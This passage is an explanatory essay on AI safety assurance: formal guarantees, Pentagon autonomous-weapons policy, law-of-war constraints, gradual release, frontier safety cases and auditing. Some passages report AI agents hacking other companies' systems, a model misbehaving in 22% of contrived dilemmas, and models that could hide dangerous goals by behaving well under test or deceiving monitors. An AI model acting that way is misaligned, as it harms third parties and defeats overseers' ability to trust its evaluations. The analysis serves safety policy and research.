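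The work continues on a small scale. Demski, who lost his job in the closure, has funding through 2026 to study tiling. Kosoy leads research at a group called CORAL while studying for a doctorate at the Technion in Israel. Kosoy also presented a paper at COLT, a leading conference on learning theory, according to its 2026 *Conference Program*. Hutter works at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University. A March 2026 conference at Carnegie Mellon University was planned for about 35 people, according to *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025).

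### Is the theory too idealised to use?

The critics have a strong case about present systems. The agents in these theorems have unlimited computation, search for proofs before acting, or choose between a few options. Deployed agents are mostly trained networks inside ordinary software, and no result in this field gives a failure rate for any of them.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* also argues that an agent's proofs about its environment depend on assumed prior probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical estimates. This is true of proofs about roads and people, but less convincing for proofs about a successor's code, because code follows exact rules. The hardware that runs the code can still fail, however.

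Defenders mostly accept that the results are not ready. Demski and colleagues write that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they can offer significant practical advice, and that they are starting with the easiest case so that they can then make it more realistic. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski argues that confusion about basic concepts, such as human values, holds back progress in AI safety. He also points out that successor trust is a version of a question people already face, which is when it is reasonable to trust a system whose actions they cannot predict in detail. A MIRI employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, says the team was a "slam dunk" at the time and that many of its ideas have become foundational to discussions of agency. Corrigibility supports this claim, since MIRI researchers helped define it and others now test language-model agents for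 it.

Engineers can often design around the Löbian obstacle, which arises when a controller's safety depends on all its future proofs being correct. Runtime assurance removes that dependence, provided that no controller can alter the monitor. A proof that a braking rule is safe, for example, concerns distances and speeds. It does not assume that whatever T proves is true, so Löb's theorem does not block it.

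Engineers have no such rule to stop an office assistant from misleading customers, so if the assistant wrote its own replacement, people would have to test each version before it ran. If it improved itself every hour, they would have little time for each test.

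## What does military use require, and can theory supply it?

Armed forces also have to decide how much testing each new version of a system needs. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. The directive allows such weapons to be developed and used under certain conditions.

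### Directive 3000.09

The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before it enters service. Some weapons are exempt, including those that engage only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles by engaging objects. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when military need is urgent. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or unarmed vehicles.

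Its four main technical demands differ in how much the methods in earlier sections can help with them:

| Demand | What it involves | What present methods can contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification and validation | Rigorous checks of hardware and software, with suitable new checks after changes | Proofs about ordinary software and small networks |
| Realistic testing | Trials against adversaries who adapt and take "realistic and practicable countermeasures" | A bound on failures in the conditions tested |
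| "Sufficient confidence" | Grounds to expect that the weapon will work as intended, stay within its commander's limits on time and area, and seldom fail | A confidence level, once somebody chooses a failure rate |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | A design that lets commanders and operators exercise judgement over the use of force | Very little until somebody defines the term |

The directive sets no numerical threshold. It requires developers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it specifies that this does not mean never engaging targets. That clarification deals with the problem of the parked cart, since a weapon that never fired would satisfy any list of prohibitions. But an "acceptable" rate could be one failure in 1,000 uses, which takes about 3,000 failure-free trials to support,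 or one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000.

The directive has an under secretary oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so officials may have set numbers for particular weapons. Outsiders have little way to find out. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

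"Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition either, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In 2016 the United States told the United Nations that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the circumstances. That flexibility is reasonable as policy, but a verifier needs a precise specification. In Just Security's example, an operator selects a particular formation of tanks, which counts as human selection of a target, but the formation has scattered by the time the weapons arrive. The directive does not settle whether the operator's decision still covers each tank.

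Two other requirements are hard to meet together. Before a weapon enters service, its developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour. They must also test changes to make sure safety features still work. Retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault, so a quick correction may invalidate much of the earlier evidence. Runtime assurance let the X-62A team fly updated agents within hours, but it enforced only physical limits, such as altitude.

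### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In early December it was still unclear whether the department had issued the new version, which was due by 3 September.

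The order directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and robust, and defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". This is demanding because a guarantee covers only the operating conditions for which its developers claim it. US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask whether 90 days was enough time to analyse how the changes might endanger American troops.

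*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would write the existing review process into law. Under the draft, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and take manual control if something fails. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and comply with international law. The department would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

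Most of these criteria are easier to check than "appropriate levels of human judgment". For example, engineers can measure how quickly an operator can stop a weapon, although they cannot prove compliance with international law as a whole. The incident reports could be especially useful because they would provide evidence from real operations, but to calculate a failure rate, the department would also have to record how often each weapon was used.

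The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, but *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that it would extend the directive to mission planning. The committee released the bill's final text on 8 December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Congress had not yet passed it, so none of the proposed criteria was law.

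### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all other weapons. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the main rules on attacks. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts its basic principles.

Distinction means attackers may target only fighters and military objects. A person's status can change quickly. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and fighters gain protection if they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the protocol requires attackers to treat that person as one.

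A high accuracy score does not show that a system can follow this rule. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians. In a town with 100 fighters and 9,900 civilians, it would label 99 fighters and 99 civilians as fighters, so half the people it labelled as fighters would be civilians.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An engineer might try to write this as

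expected civilian harm ≤ k × expected military advantage.

Nobody has agreed on a unit for military advantage or a value for k. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh military advantage and civilian harm differently. Courts instead ask what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. This test helps judges assess a decision afterwards, but it does not give a programmer a value for k.

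The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Parts of all three rules can be specified:

| Rule | What engineers can specify | What remains a matter of judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinction | Protected places on a map, and a requirement to hold fire if confidence is low | Whether a person is fighting, surrendering or doing neither |
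| Proportionality | A limit on estimated civilian harm that a commander sets in advance | Whether that harm is excessive for this advantage |
| Precaution | A final check before acting, and a rule for cancelling | What is feasible, and whether another plan would endanger fewer civilians |

Engineers do not need to formalise the whole law if they can write a stricter rule that is easier to check. For instance, a system that engages only incoming missiles rarely has to decide whether a person is a civilian, but it can still misidentify an object. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft by mistake, killing three crew members.

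### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has made the best-known attempt to build the law of war into a machine. Arkin developed the idea with US Army funding and described it in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The "ethical governor" takes its name from the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out:

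1. The planning software proposes a use of force.
2. The governor compares the situation, as the sensors report it, with stored rules from the law of war and the commander's orders.
3. It blocks the action unless at least one rule requires it and no rule forbids it.
4. It estimates the civilian harm from each available option, and blocks them all if none stays within the limit for that target.

This is runtime assurance with holding fire as the backup. Engineers could prove that the governor never releases an action when its stored facts match a prohibition. The halting problem does not prevent such a proof, because the governor checks one proposal at a time against a finite list. But as with the aircraft that registered a right turn, the proof would cover how the system acts on its stored facts, not whether those facts are accurate. If the sensors misidentified a farmer as a fighter, the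 governor could approve an unlawful attack without breaking any of its rules.

In one of Arkin's simulations, the governor blocked an attack on fighters gathered in a cemetery because the rules protected cemeteries. This case is relatively easy because a cemetery has a fixed place on a map, like the hills that Auto GCAS avoids. Recognising that somebody in an open field is trying to surrender would be much harder.

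Arkin argues that machines only have to obey the law better than people do, not perfectly. A robot does not panic or seek revenge, and it can wait for more information even if it risks being destroyed. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

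The survey shows that human conduct could be much better, but it contains no evidence about machines and gives no rate of unlawful attacks to compare with a machine's. There is no military counterpart to IIHS's comparison of Waymo with human drivers.

Some of the advantages Arkin describes do not require autonomy. A person operating a vehicle remotely is not in immediate danger either, and a governor could block that person's unlawful commands just as it would block a machine's. The operator could also check for the governor's perception errors.

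Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, objects that sensors cannot reliably distinguish civilians from fighters, and that no program understands a situation well enough to judge proportionality. Perception has improved greatly since Sharkey and Arkin began this debate, but better image recognition does not determine the value of a military advantage. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if a machine makes its own choices, it may be unfair to blame either the programmer or the commander for what it does, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Arkin's design responds by requiring a person to accept responsibility explicitly before a mission. This formally assigns responsibility, but Sparrow could reply that it is unfair to blame people for errors they could not foresee.

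Arkin has never claimed that the technology is ready, and has supported a moratorium until machines can meet the standard. His disagreement with those who want a permanent ban is therefore partly about whether there could ever be evidence that machines meet it.

### An opponent who chooses the conditions

The warehouse cart that could not detect kneeling workers would strike someone only about once in 5,000 hours, because few crossings involved a kneeling person. Anyone who wanted to cause accidents could arrange for a kneeling person at every crossing, and the rate would rise to once in 100 hours without any change to the cart.

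To state this generally, let f(c) be the probability of failure in condition c, and D(c) the share of test trials in which that condition occurs. Testing estimates the average,

average failure rate = Σ D(c) × f(c).

The average failure rate can be below one in 1,000 even if some conditions always cause a failure, as long as those conditions are rare in the tests. Suppose a system always fails in one condition, which occurs in one trial in 10,000, and never fails otherwise. A run of 3,000 trials has a 74% chance of never including that condition and so recording no failures. That result would support an upper bound of one failure in 1,000, which would be correct for the test conditions. But an opponent who could create the condition at will could make the system fail every time.

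The earlier correction for differences between testing and real use does not help here, because the opponent could make the condition 10,000 times as common as in testing. The corrected bound on the probability would then be 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

Opponents also learn from experience. Suppose an opponent has 100 ideas for defeating a system, and each has an independent 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Once an idea works, the opponent can repeat it against every copy until the system's owner finds a fix, so treating each encounter as an independent trial would badly underestimate the risk.

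A worst-case guarantee would have to state that

f(c) ≤ ε for every condition c in C,

where C contains everything an opponent could bring about. The directive's phrase "realistic and practicable countermeasures" is an informal description of C, but engineers would need a precise one. Its definition of failure makes this look difficult. The listed causes include jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and tampering with suppliers, and also "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", which nobody can list in advance.

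Even a complete list of conditions may produce too many combinations to test. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent have 1,048,576 combinations, and testing each combination 3,000 times would take more than three billion trials. A proof can cover all the combinations at once if they have a compact mathematical description. The HACMS researchers could prove that their quadcopter drops every malformed message because a message is a string of bits and exact rules determine which strings are valid. No such description exists for everything an opponent could put in front of a camera.

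Red teams are useful because they look for the worst conditions instead of sampling typical ones. Any weakness they find shows that the guarantee is false. If they find none, that result depends on the team's skill and time, so it does not give a bound that holds against a more capable opponent.

Learning theory includes some guarantees against opponents. In some problems where an agent chooses repeatedly among a few options, an algorithm's average regret shrinks towards zero even if an adversary sets the reward for every option in every round. But regret measures only how much worse the algorithm did than the best single option would have done against the same adversary, so an agent can have no regret and still fail in every round if the adversary makes every option disastrous.

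Limits on where and how long a weapon may operate are easier to guarantee than correct choices of target. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its commander's limits must stop or get an operator's input. Engineers could prove that the software enforces such a limit whatever an opponent shows the cameras, as long as the weapon's clock and position readings are correct. This would contain the effects of a mistake, but would not prevent mistakes within the limits. Stopping can also endanger people the system is defending, and an opponent may be trying to make it stop.

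Gallego also points out that if an accident could lead an ally to restrict American access to bases or airspace, adversaries would have a reason to manipulate hastily deployed systems into causing one. An opponent might therefore choose the conditions that cause the most political damage, even if the military effect is small.

### Ten Pentagon projects

There is little public evidence on how closely military AI projects follow the department's own guidance. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report that surveyed officials from ten projects. The projects include automatic target recognition and AI agents, and not all are weapons. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026.

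NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) give the main answers:

| Question | Answers from ten officials |
| --- | --- |
| Has your office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
| Are any of the project's requirements aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI? | Four answered that none were |
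| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three didn't know |

A safety case begins with a search for hazards, so the four officials who had identified no risks may be a greater concern than the six who had, although some of the projects were at an early stage. The three who did not know about monitoring are also a concern, because the directive requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon enters service. But the survey covered more than weapons, so these answers do not show that anyone broke the directive.

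GAO cautions that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, more than a year before publication. By February 2026, the department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

Testing more generally has similar problems. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the Pentagon's policies for its largest weapons programmes mostly did not reflect leading companies' practices, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. The Senate draft would make that office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against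 adaptive adversaries.

Meanwhile the department wants to use more autonomous systems. It plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command ready for initial operations by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

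### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to provide AI for fully autonomous weapons, partly because it considered its own technology too unreliable. Its contracts with the Department of War had never covered this use or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department wanted both restrictions removed. Anthropic's chief executive declined, and wrote in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

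Amodei wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he did not reject them permanently. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

The department insisted on permission for any lawful use. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to agree or risk losing a $200 million contract. The department also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar military contractors from using its technology, and to invoke a Cold War law to compel it to supply an unrestricted model. Publicly, the department said it did not intend to remove people from targeting decisions. OpenAI and xAI had accepted contracts allowing all lawful uses, although OpenAI's chief executive told staff that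 the company would seek the same two limits as Anthropic.

The department rejected Anthropic's restrictions on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). It then carried out its threat to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The June White House order that called for a new directive also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

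Neither side published a failure rate. Amodei's statement did not specify how reliable a system would have to be, and the department did not present evidence that Anthropic's models were reliable enough. Allowing "any lawful use" would still require somebody to decide whether a particular weapon was reliable enough. The law of war forbids weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, so a sufficiently unreliable weapon would be unlawful.

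The department can reasonably reply that it has its own tests and reviews for making that decision, and that elected governments should control their armed forces. But those tests depend partly on information that only the developer has, such as how a model was trained and how it has failed elsewhere. The developer knows much less about the mission than the department does. A convincing safety case would need both kinds of knowledge, so the failure to agree on joint research is a practical loss as well as a political one.

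### The Red Cross position and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended new binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It wants states to ban those whose effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. It also wants states to ban the use of these weapons against people and to limit other uses, including by type of target, area, duration and degree of human supervision.

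Formal methods could help with some of these rules. A proof that a weapon will stay inside an area or stop after a set time would make its effects more predictable. But the proposed ban on targeting people would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

One reason is that the law of war places duties on people. The commander who orders an attack has to judge whether that attack is lawful in its particular circumstances. A low failure rate is measured over many uses, so the commander cannot use it to predict what the weapon will target an hour later. The ICRC doubts that a commander who cannot foresee this can fulfil those duties.

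The other reason is ethical. The ICRC and many campaigners argue that killing a person on the basis of sensor data and software, without anyone deciding to kill that particular person, violates human dignity. On this view, it matters how people decide to kill, as well as how many civilians die.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reasonably reply that artillery shells also kill people whom no one has individually chosen, and that if a machine would kill fewer civilians, banning it on principle could lead to more civilian deaths. The ICRC's supporters can answer that someone at least chose where and when to fire the shell. The two sides would still disagree even if they accepted the same failure rates.

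For more than a decade, governments have discussed possible rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* called for a binding agreement by 2026. Just Security attributes the lack of progress partly to disagreement over how to define these weapons. The convention's members also decide by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that most support. At their conference in Geneva in November 2026, they extended their expert group's work to 2028 but did not authorise it to negotiate a treaty.

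## Can deployment be justified without a guarantee?

Most AI systems in use today have no formal guarantee, and people who accept the same evidence about a system can still disagree about whether to deploy it. Some would ban any powerful AI whose developers cannot put a number on the risk. Others would accept any system that does less harm than whatever it replaces. Companies that build the most advanced models release them gradually and watch for problems. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that delay is the greater danger in military AI. Most of the disagreement is about the inputs to a single calculation.

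### Comparing benefit with loss

The usual rule is to deploy a system if its expected benefit exceeds its expected loss:

B > p × L.

Deploying the system now instead of later gives people a benefit B, which includes any harm it prevents. If the system fails with probability p and failure causes a loss L, the expected loss is pL. Deployment is justified only if pL is no greater than B, so the highest acceptable failure probability is B/L.

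Suppose a firm uses an AI agent for two jobs. In each job, the agent saves £100 a day and fails on one day in 1,000. One job is planning deliveries, where a failure sends lorries to the wrong towns and costs £20,000 to put right. The other is controlling the ammonia that cools a frozen-food store, where a failure releases the gas and destroys the £10 million business.

| | Delivery planning | Ammonia cooling |
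| --- | --- | --- |
| Saving per day | £100 | £100 |
| Expected loss per day | £20 | £10,000 |
| Highest acceptable failure rate | 1 in 200 days | 1 in 100,000 days |
| After a failure | The firm fixes the fault and carries on | The firm no longer exists |

The same failure rate is acceptable for planning deliveries and 100 times too high for cooling the store. Besides the size of the loss, it matters whether the firm would survive a failure and who would be harmed. If the cooling agent saved £12,000 a day, the rule would favour using it, but the firm would have only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 days and a 16% chance of surviving five years. An investor with small stakes in hundreds of such firms could accept those odds, because the savings across all of them would exceed the losses. People who live next to the store would get none of the savings and might breathe the gas. If a failure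 could ruin a whole society, there would be no other societies whose savings could offset the loss.

Not knowing p makes the difference larger. Suppose the engineers think there is a 90% chance that the agent fails once in 100,000 days and a 10% chance that it fails once in 100. The average is still about one in 1,000, so the expected loss on the first day barely changes. In delivery planning, the firm can try the agent. If it is the unreliable kind, it will probably fail within a few months, and the firm will lose £20,000 and switch it off. In the cooling job, a failure would destroy the firm, so the engineers need evidence from somewhere else. For example, 300 failure-free days in a realistic simulator would lower their average estimate of the failure rate to about one in 15,500, which is still too high for an agent that saves £100 a day.

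Sometimes nobody can defend even a rough probability. The rule then gives no answer, and people have to decide what to do by default.

### A ban on AI without safety bounds

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes making artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) illegal unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds. He compares this to medicines, which companies may not sell in the United States without figures on side effects.

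This makes most sense for losses like the ammonia leak, where nobody can safely learn the failure rate by trial and error. It also places the burden of proof on developers, who know most about their systems and profit from them. Tegmark adds that ordinary safeguards only try to prevent harm, which is not enough against a superintelligent opponent. To show that proofs are possible, he describes how he and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted its algorithm as Python code, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. But addition has an exact specification, and nobody has one for a general-purpose assistant.

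The comparison with medicines supports a standard weaker than proof. Clinical trials give only statistical bounds, and regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval because trials miss rarer effects. Regulators also weigh risks against benefits, so they accept side effects from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a headache pill. But a trial of an AI model is weaker evidence than a drug trial of the same size because, unlike a drug, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and attackers can search for inputs that make it cause harm.

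Requiring developers to state an upper bound on the chance of catastrophe might not achieve much by itself if the rule doesn't say how low the bound must be. A developer could comply by reporting that the chance is below 10%. Publishing such a figure would at least let the public object to it.

### Less harm than the alternative

A ban can also lead to deaths that the banned system would have prevented. Suppose self-driving cars caused 20% fewer deaths per mile than American drivers did in 2013. They would prevent about 218 deaths over 100 billion miles, and a regulator who waited for a proof would lose that benefit. The robotaxi studies show that such comparisons are possible, at least for types of crash that happen often enough to measure.

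A lower rate of harm can still mean more harm in total. If autonomous warehouse carts injure half as many people per hour as forklift drivers, but are so cheap that the firm runs them for three times as many hours, injuries rise by 50%.

Averages can also hide the risk that many copies of a system fail together. Suppose each of 10,000 human drivers has a one-in-10,000 chance of crashing on a given day, so there is one crash a day on average. Now suppose 10,000 driverless cars share software that has a one-in-10,000 chance each day of making all of them crash. The average is still one crash a day, but 10,000 crashes happen on a single day about once every 27 years. Hospitals could not cope with that many crashes at once, and several years of data would probably contain no crashes, making the driverless fleet look perfectly safe.

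The comparison also needs a record of how well the alternative performs. No such record exists for unlawful attacks by soldiers, or for new kinds of work, such as having an agent read every email in a large company. Even for driving, the best evidence became available only after companies had put driverless cars on the road.

### Gradual release

Developers of frontier AI try to solve this problem by starting small. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework identify dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards each company plans to have when a model acquires them. The companies test a model before release, may limit who can use it, and monitor its use.

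This approach generates evidence that nobody could get by waiting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on California's law on frontier AI, describes a dilemma for governments, which may entrench bad policies if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they act too late.

Gradual release can limit harm even when nobody knows the failure rate. Suppose monitoring catches each failure with probability m, and the developer withdraws the system as soon as it catches one. The expected number of failures, including the one it catches, is then at most

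1/m.

If monitoring catches one failure in five, about five failures happen before the developer withdraws the system, whether over a week or a year. This is a strong argument for gradual release where society can tolerate five failures. The argument doesn't hold if the first failure could be catastrophic, if many copies fail at once, or if monitoring never catches a certain kind of failure, such as skilful deception.

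Withdrawal also has to work. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall model weights it has published or dangerous instructions a user has already copied.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Gradual release requires such disclosure, which gives developers a chance to fix the problem. But the hacked companies had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and withdrawing the agents would not undo the break-ins.

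### Safety cases for frontier models

A developer that releases a model under one of these frameworks needs an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. At present, such a safety case usually rests on one or more of three claims:

- **The model lacks a dangerous ability.** Testers give it tasks that are easier than the dangerous one, and if it fails them, they infer that it could not do the dangerous one either. The claim can expire quickly. Singer and colleagues note that models have now found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities, a risk that used to be hypothetical.
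- **Safeguards are sufficient.** The model may have the ability, but filters, monitoring and limits on access prevent people or the model itself from using it to do serious harm. Red teams can test this claim.
- **The model's dispositions are safe.** It could cause harm and might get past the safeguards, but it would not try. This is the hardest claim to test.

Anthropic published an example in October 2025, a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against people's interests in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low, though not negligible, mainly because the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and probably could not carry out complicated sabotage without getting caught. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the report and agreed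 with its overall conclusion.

The premise about goals is the weakest. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released alongside Opus 4, misbehaved in 22% of runs in Kutasov and colleagues' fictional dilemmas. This does not contradict the premise, because a model can behave badly in a contrived situation without pursuing a hidden goal everywhere else. But the premise is hard to verify, because a model with a hidden goal would have a reason to behave well in tests.

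By Bayes' rule, how much a pass on safety tests lowers the estimated risk depends on how likely a dangerous model is to pass them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous goal, and a safe model would pass all the tests 90% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 1% to about 0.06%. If it would pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 0.89%. Nobody knows which pass rate is closer to the truth. The argument for deployment therefore has to rely heavily on the claim about ability, which becomes weaker with each more capable model.

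### Delay as the greater danger

Hegseth's AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, tells military leaders to treat slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". It calls for the department to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive non-statutory requirements, and the strategy lists testing and certification policies among the possible "blockers". Hegseth repeated the argument three days later in *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX* and promised to treat barriers to testing and data sharing as operational risks.

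Delaying deployment can lead to deaths in a war. Suppose a new interceptor drone would save ten lives a month, and further tests would take three months. Waiting for the tests would then lead to 30 deaths that the drone could have prevented. If there is a 20% chance that the tests would reveal a fault that would otherwise kill 100 people, they would save 20 lives on average, so the army should deploy the drone now. If the fault would kill 1,000 people, the tests would save 200 lives on average, so the army should wait.

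The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the size of the two risks, and the strategy estimates neither. It also applies the same judgement to very different systems. One of its projects gives AI models to three million military and civilian staff, and another develops agents for battle management, including "kill chain execution". An attack on the wrong people is much harder to correct than a bad meeting summary. The strategy calls for rapid trials in which failure speeds up learning. This is the reasoning behind gradual release, and it has the same limits.

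The 30-day target also leaves little time to gather evidence. To support a failure rate below one in 1,000, testers would have to complete about 100 failure-free trials a day, and they may have to repeat the trials for the next model. Testers can run that many office tasks on computers, but an army cannot hold 100 realistic field exercises a day. Moving fast is less useful if an opponent can easily defeat the system. If both sides in an arms race skip tests to get ahead, they may end up with less reliable weapons and no lead.

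Inkstick's opinion article *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by how quickly the department adopts technology, not by how reliable the technology is. This is slightly unfair, because the strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact". But it does not call for measuring how often systems fail.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the White House has since made reliability a term of AI contracts. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board may be able to waive parts of it, but the board could not waive the review process if the Senate's draft became law.

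### Current rules on auditing

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to try to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, and to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

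SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

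Some US states have gone further. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit. In Europe, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

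| Rule | What developers must do about risk | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Set minimum standards for their own controls | An external auditor, with no deadline for results |
| California and New York laws | Publish a framework and assess catastrophic risks | None required |
| Illinois law | The same | A yearly audit of compliance, from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Set acceptable risk levels before deployment | Independent evaluation, with exemptions |

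None of these rules requires a formal guarantee or sets a maximum probability of harm. The EU code comes closest to what Tegmark wants. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, says that developers who sign the code commit to estimating how likely and how severe each major risk is. But the developers set the acceptable level of risk themselves, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

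The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people in one incident. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the bill specifies no probability. Developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the auditor checks whether they have substantially complied with the law. A warehouse firm could pass a similar audit by testing its carts with standing dummies, as its own rules required, but the carts could still run over kneeling workers.

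An audit like this can still be useful because the bill's rules make it harder for a developer to ignore inconvenient evidence. The auditor can see the developer's unredacted documents, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. However, the penalties are modest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

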